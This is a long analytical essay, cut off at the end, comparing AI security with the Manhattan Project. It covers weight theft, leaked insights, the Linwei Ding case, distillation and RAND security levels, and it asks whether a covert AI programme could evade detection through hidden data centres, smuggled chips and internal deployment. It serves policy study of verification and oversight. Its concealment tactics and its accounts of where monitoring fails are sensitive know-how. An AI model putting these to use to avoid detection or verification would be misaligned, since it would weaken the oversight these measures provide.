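| 10,000 typed pages | 26 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 26 seconds |
| An insight in 1,000 characters | 1 kilobyte | Under a hundred-thousandth of a second | A thousandth of a second |

The size of the weights helps protect them only if the developer limits how much data can leave its servers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes copying weights as trivial for anyone with "unthrottled access" to them. A limit might turn a theft of a few hours into one of several weeks, which gives security staff time to notice. Storing each number in two bytes instead of one would double these times, but size alone would not protect any realistic file.

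Such a limit would not stop an insight from getting out. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. "Lock Down the Labs", part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), also warns of leaks at San Francisco parties and adds that a spy could just look through the office windows.

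That may exaggerate how easy it is to benefit from a leak, because a person who hears a good idea also has to recognise that it is good. The Berkeley paper on neptunium was in print for nearly three years before Kurchatov saw why it mattered. A modern AI laboratory can test a rumour more easily than Kurchatov could, but it hears many rumours, and each test uses compute and researchers' time.

### Does scale make spying less important?

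Some people expect AI to keep improving mainly because developers train larger models with more compute and data, using widely known methods. If they are right, AI may have no secret comparable to implosion, and a rival short of chips would gain little from stolen ideas. Spying therefore seems to matter less the more progress depends on scale.

The available figures suggest that both scale and ideas matter. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months, according to the research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. That amounts to a threefold gain a year from better algorithms. Developers have also been using about five times as much compute each year to train their leading models. Together these give a fifteenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", and the share that comes from algorithms,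 counted in multiplications, is

log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 41%

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and its methods are a year out of date. The leader's tenfold advantage in compute and threefold advantage in methods then multiply to thirtyfold. If the rival steals all the leader's methods, the advantage falls to tenfold. That is a large gain, but the rival is still well behind and can't close the rest of the gap by stealing more ideas. So the argument is partly right about insights, at least if the historical averages still hold.

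The scale of AI training makes model weights a better target for theft, even if it makes ideas a worse one, because the weights are what all the compute produces. The more a developer spends on training, the more a thief saves by copying the result. No spy could have walked out of Oak Ridge or Hanford with enough fissile material for a bomb, but an AI developer's data centres produce a file.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a thief without much compute could use a stolen model but couldn't train its successor when it went out of date. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 would fit in the memory of one or two servers full of AI chips. That would be enough for a small group of users, though serving millions of customers would take many more servers.

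Building at a large scale also requires knowing how to make thousands of chips work together as one computer. Somebody has to design the network and the software that coordinate them. Developers keep much of this work secret, and the best-documented AI thief stole this kind of information.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen living in the United States, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates his uploads of confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and the jury saw evidence about more than 2,000 pages. News reports therefore give different totals, as Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing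 secret AI chip technology* shows.

The files described Google's specialised AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a supercomputer. The charges concerned the hardware and software used to make models, and the accounts of the trial don't mention any weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and wrote "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That would have been harder than the document implied. Zhisuan would have needed thousands of chips, and American export restrictions limit Chinese access to the most advanced ones. It would also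 have needed engineers who could adapt Google's designs to whatever hardware it could get.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). But on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

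The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions affect five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

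Klaus Fuchs got 14 years for giving the Soviets atomic secrets. A private-sector thief may face a much lighter sentence, though the comparison is a little unfair because Fuchs passed military secrets to a foreign government. A government programme that classified its work could threaten thieves with much longer sentences than that, and prosecutors might not need to prove which government a thief had hoped to help.

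### Changing jobs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less success in court with a complaint about staff who left for a competitor. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information when they moved there, including source code for the Grok chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed an early version of the case in February 2026 and the final version on 15 June. She ruled that xAI couldn't file it again.

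The final ruling centred on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok. Lin found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced him to take trade secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She thought xAI had equated asking a recruit about his past work with obtaining secrets from him, according to Sabah's *Elon Musk'ın şirketi xAI'ın 'ticari sırlarını çaldığı' iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*, a Turkish report based on The Wall Street Journal. The decision cleared OpenAI but did not settle what Li had done. Chen (2026) notes in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* that xAI had sued him separately.

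Lin's distinction is hard to apply in practice. An engineer who changes jobs must leave the files behind but will remember which experiments failed, which settings made training unstable and which ideas the old team thought promising. Dario Amodei helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback while he was at OpenAI. He and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic, bringing years of experience with them without needing to steal anything.

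Hiring someone from the programme is often more useful than stealing a document. As with the TEA laser, it helps to have someone who has already made the technology work. The recruit can also answer questions for years without the need for secret meetings.

California, where several of the leading American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from working for a competitor. A secret government programme could impose tighter rules, but it couldn't make its staff forget what they had learned. It would also have to recruit from companies whose other employees already knew much of the same material.

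### Why would someone spy?

Loyalty to a home country could motivate some AI spies, though no country now appeals to educated people abroad as the Soviet Union did to the atomic spies. Ord suggests that a belief in openness could also lead people to leak. Many programmers think software should be free for anyone to use and study. An employee who feared that one government or company would gain too much power from AI might reason much as Theodore Hall did about an American monopoly on the bomb.

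Money is probably a stronger motive than it was at Los Alamos. Ding hoped to build a business on what he took. Useful AI knowledge has a large commercial market, and someone who sells it to a company may face a fairly short prison sentence. Motives can also be hard to separate. Evidence at Ding's trial showed that he applied to a Chinese government talent programme and promised to help build the country's computing infrastructure, which could be read as patriotism or as a search for funding.

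Martin and Mercer write in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, rather than joining in order to infiltrate it. Ding had been at Google for about three years before the uploads began, and Hall approached the Soviets after months at Los Alamos. A background check at hiring can't detect a decision made later.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is a spy, too. By some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and hardly any of them are likely to be spies. The American government's treatment of Qian Xuesen shows how badly driving such people away can turn out.

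### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, requires no spy. In 2025 OpenAI suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's o1 to build R1, which also reasons step by step. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

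These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them. The accusers can see their own users' requests but not how a rival trained its model. A rival may also get copied answers indirectly, since people often post the output of AI models online.

A distilled model has its own weights and may have quite a different design from the original, so AI Frontiers is misleading when it describes distillation as partly reconstructing a model's weights. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, usually those covered by the questions its developer asked the original. The developer doesn't necessarily learn how the original was trained. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, so copied answers would have revealed more about what o1 could do than about how OpenAI had made it.

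DeepSeek had substantial resources. It reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of V3, an earlier model, but that figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. Analysts cited in the RAND study put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit its success partly to new algorithms and partly to distillation from reasoning models, without saying whose. Even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleged, it probably still needed its own engineers and a great deal of equipment.

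A secret programme could prevent most distillation by letting no outsider use its models. Companies can't do that, because they make their money from customers. The programme could also keep its best models off the internet. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that nobody yet knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure its secrets are safe.

### Would ideas leak within two years?

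Ord allows two months to two years for ideas to leak from even a very secure AI project, and the wartime leaks fit that range. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow within months, and word of plutonium took about two years.

Ord concludes from this that developers have to research how to control powerful AI while they build it, rather than waiting until it is about to reach human-level ability. Rivals would have the same ideas and be only slightly behind, so the leader would have almost no time to spare for safety.

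The Soviets quickly learned the leaked ideas behind the bomb but, short of uranium, still finished four years after the Americans. Leaked ideas may be more likely to produce a close rival in AI, because several companies already have large numbers of chips and people who know how to use them. A new idea could be the only thing they are missing.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 is dated 22 January 2025, a little over four months later. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were also about four months behind the best closed ones. Both gaps are towards the short end of Ord's range.

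But these gaps don't measure leaks, because they don't show whether a rival caught up by reading papers, hiring people, studying a product, distilling it or having the same idea independently. The release of o1 also showed that its general approach worked, somewhat as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb did. A secret programme wouldn't announce its success, so its rivals might take longer to catch up.

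The gap also depends on the starting date. Ord counts from the breakthrough, and OpenAI must have had its method working for some time before it released anything. Counting from then makes the gap between o1 and R1 longer than four months, though probably still within two years. The figure for open models has the same weakness, because it compares public release dates.

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner made a bolder forecast that America would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and the forecast remains unproven. Chinese developers did learn to make strong reasoning models in that time, but they could have done so without stolen secrets. Any successful theft might still be unknown, so it is hard to say what public evidence could have refuted the forecast.

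Ord's advice about safety still holds despite most of these doubts, because it doesn't really depend on spies. If competitors are only a few months behind, for whatever reason, the leader has only a few months for precautions. A programme whose existence and ideas both stayed secret might have a longer lead, but it couldn't be sure of this when making its plans. In 1944 Groves's staff wrongly believed that they had kept the Soviets from learning anything substantial.

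Ideas for making AI safer can also leak, and a rival who stole them might build a safer system. A programme that keeps its safety methods secret loses that benefit, though it could publish many of them without revealing how to build a more capable model. But some safety methods also make models more capable. Learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and much more useful.

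### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAND's scale for comparing a developer's defences with the people who might attack them. The scale was first used for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to insights.

| Level | Should stop | What protecting insights involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
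| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Good ordinary company practice |
| 3 | Organised crime and most insiders | Classified documents, separate networks, a programme to detect insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Isolated sites, vetting to government standards, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | The same kinds of measures, with stricter compartments |

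A company can apply different levels to different assets, such as level 4 to its weights and level 2 to its insights. Nevo points out that few employees have to read the full weights directly, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. Insights are harder to protect because researchers develop them by talking to each other. The RAND study treats compartmentalisation as the central principle, and its two highest levels would change how an organisation does research.

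The twenty experts RAND consulted rated the risks from people and weak procedures, such as employees giving away too much at conferences or social events, as serious even when the attacker was not very capable. Besides careless talk, an AI programme would have to guard against quiet spies with proper clearance, which Groves largely failed to do.

Developers don't publish which security level they have reached. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Security*, a talk about data centres, says some laboratories had kept weights on researchers' own computers, a practice she expected to fade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already follow many of the measures for levels 1 and 2. They say these companies could start on level 3 now, which suggests that at least some haven't finished it.

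Level 5 is almost certainly still out of reach. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out only in May 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff procedures. Such a programme would be unnecessary if companies could already buy all of these.

Harris and Harris (2025) give the most alarming account in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They write that laboratory insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Harris and Harris add that most of the laboratories have since improved their security somewhat.

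Harris and Harris rely mostly on anonymous sources, nobody has independently confirmed the thefts of weights, and a joke among colleagues is weak evidence. They also want the government to start preparing secure facilities, and frequent thefts would support their case. But the lack of public cases doesn't show that they are wrong. The atomic spies' worst thefts took years to come to light, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to tell its customers.

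### Could a model carry the know-how?

The comparisons with the bomb so far assume that skill stays in people's heads. That may be changing, because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. In February 2025, insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was writing up to half the code at their laboratory, and that they expected the share to reach three-quarters by the end of the year.

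The RAND study distinguishes between weights, which let a thief use one model, and insights, which let a thief build more. A model that is good at AI research would blur that distinction, because whoever copied its weights could run many copies of a capable research assistant at once. Unlike Fuchs's courier, the assistant could answer an engineer's questions. The original laboratory would also still have the model, whereas it loses a scientist who defects.

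The know-how a thief would gain from a stolen model depends on how it was trained. A model trained mainly on public material could help with programming and running experiments in general, but would contain little information about its developer's secrets. If the developer had also trained it on internal code, results and discussions, it might provide some of the tacit knowledge that documents usually leave out, for example by explaining why a method worked or recognising a mistake that the staff had made before.

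A stolen model trained on a developer's internal work may not be enough to replace experienced researchers. Much of a researcher's judgement, such as a decision not to bother with an experiment, may never appear in the model's training data. Models also make confident mistakes, which a thief without experienced staff would find harder to catch, and the thief would still need compute to test the model's suggestions. Nobody seems to have publicly tested how far such a model would help. A developer could do so by asking two equally able teams to reproduce one of its unpublished methods, one with a model trained on its internal work and the other with a model trained only on public material.

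If the first team did much better, compartmentalisation would face a new version of Oppenheimer's problem at Los Alamos. An AI research assistant is most useful when it has been trained on every group's results, but any employee allowed to use it might then learn things from outside his own compartment, and anyone who copied it would get what it had learned from every group. The programme could train a separate model for each group, but each would be trained on fewer results and probably be less useful.

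## Could a large AI programme be kept hidden?

A programme is easier to protect from spies if no foreign government knows it exists. Many people who think about advanced AI doubt that a serious programme could be kept that secret. They think it would need the world's best researchers, and that everyone would notice them disappearing to a single site.

People who make this argument assume that the programme would need a large share of the field, that outsiders would notice who was missing, and that peacetime, unlike the war, would offer no innocent explanation for their absence. These assumptions are weaker than they seem. But an AI programme also needs buildings full of chips, which are harder to hide than people.

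### Would anyone miss the researchers?

Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the number of people who can advance the leading AI systems is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of superhuman AI. His low figure covers the technical staff of the leading companies. Counting every software engineer and chip company employee would give tens of millions, but few of them have the necessary skills.

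A secret programme wouldn't need all of these people. Suppose it recruited 300 out of 30,000, and that one in eight of the 30,000 changes jobs in a normal year. The number who move in an ordinary month is then

30,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 310

so recruiters could spread 300 departures over a year without changing the total much. The turnover rate is invented, but the sum suggests that the number of departures wouldn't give the programme away. The names might. Journalists report it when a famous researcher changes employer, and former colleagues would want to know where he had gone. A programme that needed the twenty best-known people in the field would have a problem, but one that could manage with capable people known mainly to their colleagues would have much less of one.

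Publications are also less revealing than they used to be. Flerov's inference from missing papers worked because physicists had published freely before the war. The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its nuclear inspections, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. But the leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods to themselves. An engineer at one of them could join a secret project without any visible change in publication record, though a university professor who suddenly stopped publishing would be more conspicuous.

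The researchers might not have to work in one place. The physicists at Los Alamos had to be near the explosives and the plutonium, but an AI researcher can run an experiment on chips a thousand miles away. A government could leave most of the staff in a company's existing offices and change only what they work on. Commercial competition would then provide the cover that the war once did, because people already expect engineers at AI companies to keep their work confidential.

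### What a data centre gives away

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, ranks them in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site at New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic share is first, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is second at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene is third at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

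Oak Ridge used about 1% of the electricity generated in the United States during the war, as some popular accounts of the Manhattan Project say, though others say a tenth and many say a seventh. Its plants needed a few hundred megawatts, while American power stations generated roughly 280 billion kilowatt-hours in 1944, an average of about 32,000 megawatts. A seventh of that would be about 4,600 megawatts, more than four times what the New Carlisle data centre can draw. A single AI data centre can therefore use more power than all of wartime Oak Ridge, though the country's electricity supply is also much larger now.

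Electricity is only one of the traces that a large AI programme leaves.

| Trace | What it can reveal | How a programme might hide it or explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A new demand of a hundred megawatts or more | Its own generators, or a site that already used a lot of power |
| Cooling | Whether a site is running, and roughly how large it is | Equipment inside the building, or heat spread over a wide area |
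| Construction | Where the site is and when work began | A converted factory, an old mine or a false purpose |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling units and power lines as they appear | A roof that looks like any other |
| Chip purchases | How many chips somebody has, and of what kind | Front companies, mixed orders and smuggling |
| Money | Hiring, chip rental and payments to suppliers | A secret budget, or a large company's ordinary spending |
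| Talk | What the site is for and who works there | Oaths, compartmentalisation and the threat of prison |

Outsiders can learn a lot about large data centres from public information. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment in satellite and aerial photographs, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Its staff count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power and number of chips. The cooling estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Building permits fill some of the gaps, and thermal video from drones helps show when a site has started operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a firm called SemiAnalysis that sells companies a similar model. Governments have better satellites and can also use spies.

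The method also works abroad, where researchers can't rely on American permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts the computing capacity of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. In November 2026 Epoch lowered its estimate of the site's power from 184 to 170 megawatts (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). That correction doesn't show how accurate either figure is. But the data centre's existence and rough size are known, and Huawei doesn't seem to have tried to hide it.

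A hidden site could be much smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. That was the size of the leading data centre in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could probably power 100,000 H100s without using the public grid.

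Chips are also getting more efficient, by about 1.6 times a year. If that continues for five years, the same amount of computing will need only

130 ÷ 1.6⁵ ≈ 12 megawatts

and the world already has about 500 data centres that use more than 10. A site of that size would be hard to pick out. It would also fall further behind the leaders each year unless it grew, because they would have the better chips as well. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that governments can probably see each other's AI projects fairly well at the moment, since training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

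### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case in which a government puts the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in sealed capsules on the seabed. The cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules and 150 to 200 megawatts of power. On a smaller scale, Microsoft tested one capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company runs a small commercial cluster off Hainan.

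The sea would hide the heat quite well. To stand out from natural variation, the cluster would have to warm the surface by about 0.3°C. Suppose that 200 megawatts of heat enters a current 100 metres wide and mixes through the top 10 metres of water. Each cubic metre of seawater absorbs about 4 million joules for every degree it warms, so the slowest current that keeps the warming below 0.3°C is

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

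and coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a calm lake or inlet, the water could warm by 0.7°C or more, enough for a satellite to notice.

Microphones might work a little better. The cluster's transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listener would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside another country's territorial waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so the listener would still have to show that the sound came from a data centre.

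Building and repairing the cluster would be much riskier. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle a large enough power cable. They normally broadcast their positions, and a ship that switches off its transmitter attracts attention. The hardware also needs constant care. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and staff couldn't walk over to make repairs.

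Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building than to put a cluster on the seabed. Chips could arrive at a factory in normal deliveries, and nobody would wonder why people went to work there. That seems right, though they compared the alternatives only briefly. A data centre disguised as a factory would still have to get rid of its heat, and once running it would be easier to find than a cluster on the seabed.

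### Buying chips without being noticed

Buyers have already hidden large numbers of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export restrictions. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling.

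C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes one way to hide chip purchases on a small scale. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. The buyers often hid Nvidia processors inside large orders covering many products and suppliers. A later C4ADS report (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and identified owners who C4ADS thinks may have ties to China.

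Smugglers have therefore moved enough chips for several of 2024's largest data centres. They presumably sold them to many buyers, though, while a secret programme would have to gather a great many in one place. Showing that somebody evaded export controls is also easier than finding out what they did with the chips. An American programme wouldn't need smugglers, because the government could take over part of a company's existing supply. The only sign might be that the company had fewer chips for its customers.

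Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is much more optimistic about finding chips. It describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for America and China to agree to inspect each other's data centres. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in enormous buildings and the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. It thinks a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

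The author contributed some of the writing to the proposal, and the estimate assumes that the American government carries out the plan well. The estimate also seems high for China. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total, and customer records identify only the first buyer, not the person who ends up with the smuggled chips. Many of these chips are probably in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway, but if even a small share were hidden elsewhere, they would exceed 1.5%. Astral Codex Ten admits that the plan would work only for a limited time. If a dangerous system ever needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, no inspection scheme could find everyone with that hardware.

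### A visible building with a hidden purpose

A government trying to keep a programme secret would probably do better to hide its purpose than its buildings. This approach mostly worked for Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and it suits data centres even better, because one training a dangerous new model can look just like one answering customers' questions.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its photographs may not show who owns the chips in a data centre or who uses them. For example, it lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user, which nobody could have learned from counting rooftop fans in a photograph.

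A secret AI data centre would also have many others to hide among. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced projects since early 2021 that would each need over 100 megawatts. Developers of the largest AI sites plan to build their own power supplies, separate from the grid. A huge windowless plant with its own power station was a strange sight in 1943, but such projects are now fairly common in the United States. A secret site would be harder to hide in most other countries, since North America accounted for 80% of the power planned in projects proposed in 2025.

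A company could hide a powerful model without constructing any new buildings, by training it and letting only its own staff use it. Researchers call this internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect this to become more common because companies may gain more from keeping a very capable system to themselves than from selling access to it. They admit that they, like outsiders generally, know little about how companies now use their own models.

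*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies' legal obligations mostly begin when they release a system to the public. Customers and journalists then start finding its faults, which puts pressure on the company to fix them. A model that stays inside the company doesn't get this scrutiny, so the government may not know how capable the company's best system is, even if the company is obeying the law.

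A company could probably hide a model's abilities for several months without much trouble, but hiding them for several years would be much harder. A company that spends billions on training needs to earn the money back, usually by releasing something, although a government contract could replace the lost income. Its employees also talk to friends and move to competitors. Other companies might build something similar in the meantime.

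### If AI does the research

The argument about missing researchers holds only if the programme needs a lot of researchers. That may change, as Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, within several years. A secret programme needs both experts and chips until then, but afterwards it would need only chips and a copy of a capable enough model.

Having fewer people would also mean less talk. Suppose each member of staff has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the programme in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them does so is

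1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

for a staff of 1,000, and

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

for a staff of 100. The real chance depends on who is listening. Germany and Japan apparently never took advantage of the Manhattan Project's many leaks.

A small group might also do useful research with very little equipment. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique could find every group of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden group with eight chips would need a much larger site to find out which of its promising ideas worked at scale.

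### How inspectors would search for a secret programme

Scher's paper examines how governments could enforce an international agreement banning some AI research. No such agreement exists, but one violation he considers is a secret national project to build superhuman AI, so the paper also covers how to detect one. He lists 28 methods, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective.

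He suggests paying whistleblowers, as America's Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant from a secret AI programme might also need asylum for his family. Whistleblowers can explain what a building is for, which satellites cannot. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblowers can also expose a project that has spread its chips over many small sites, as can records that follow each chip from the factory.

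Inspectors could also interview researchers and ask whether they had done forbidden work. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets its inspectors question plant staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from a bullying inspector, but if his government runs the secret programme, he could hardly admit to it with an official in the room.

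Several other methods track people. Inspectors could follow hiring through financial records, put monitoring software on researchers' work computers, and check which doors their badges open and when. Companies already do some of this to catch employees with a secret second job. At an organisation that has agreed to inspections, such records might show that a researcher was spending a lot of time somewhere else, but inspectors would learn nothing directly from them about a laboratory they had never heard of.

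Lie detectors would help only a little. The CIA and the National Security Agency test all their staff with them, but scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable. Suppose that inspectors test 20,000 researchers, 200 of whom work for a secret programme, and that the machine catches 80% of the liars and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 160 guilty people and 1,980 innocent ones, so the share of flagged people who are guilty is

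160 ÷ (160 + 1,980) ≈ 7%

Inspectors could still use the results to decide whom to investigate further, and they need only one honest confession. But nearly 2,000 innocent researchers would be under suspicion, and some governments would treat them badly.

Searches for buildings would produce false alarms too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that techniques for detecting underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel or bunker. Inspectors would have to visit the site to find out. Baker and colleagues propose inspecting suspicious sites that show up in infrared images, asking suppliers who has bought specialised equipment, and comparing finished data centres with their plans to rule out hidden rooms. The chemical weapons treaty allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member country, and the host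 can't refuse. No government has ever used that right, which suggests that governments find it awkward to make an accusation serious enough to justify a search.

Scher considers a data centre hidden from inspectors the hardest problem. Most of the technical methods he lists work only on chips whose owners have declared them. Testing new models for unexplained improvements, for example, requires access to the models. He also warns that a government could use many of these methods to spy on political opponents or suppress legitimate research. Without an agreement, a country that suspects its rival today has no right to interview anyone. It can use spies, informants and trade records, much as the Soviet Union could in the 1940s, and it can now use satellites too.

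### What do travel restrictions reveal?

China has gradually tightened restrictions on foreign travel by its AI researchers. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans. By May 2026 some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

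In September the government extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, as The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The authorities had already reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, from leaving while investigating its $2 billion sale to Meta.

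Most of these details come from anonymous sources, and the ministry responsible didn't respond to requests for comment. It is unclear how many people the rules cover. Similar ideas exist elsewhere, such as the travel limits in RAND's higher security levels, but those are proposals for developers, not laws.

The reported aim of these restrictions is to stop technology and talented people from leaving, and Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state companies in the same way. The restrictions are not evidence of a secret programme, but a foreign intelligence service that learned who needed permission would have a list of the people China considers most important. It could guess at part of the list by noticing who had stopped coming to conferences abroad.

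The restrictions could also make a secret programme easier to hide. If only a few researchers suddenly stopped travelling, their absence would suggest that they had joined a secret project. When hundreds of people at many companies need permission to travel, most absences have an ordinary explanation, and those who have joined such a project are harder to pick out. The argument about missing researchers assumes that this kind of cover is unavailable in peacetime, but a broad rule provides some of it.

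It may also drive away some of the people it is meant to keep. Engineers who want an international career may leave before officials consider them important enough to need permission.

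## Should advanced AI research be moved into a secret government programme?

China restricts its AI researchers' travel but leaves them in private companies. Some Americans expect their government to go much further by gathering the best researchers in a single national project and guarding it as General Groves guarded Los Alamos.

### From forecast to slogan

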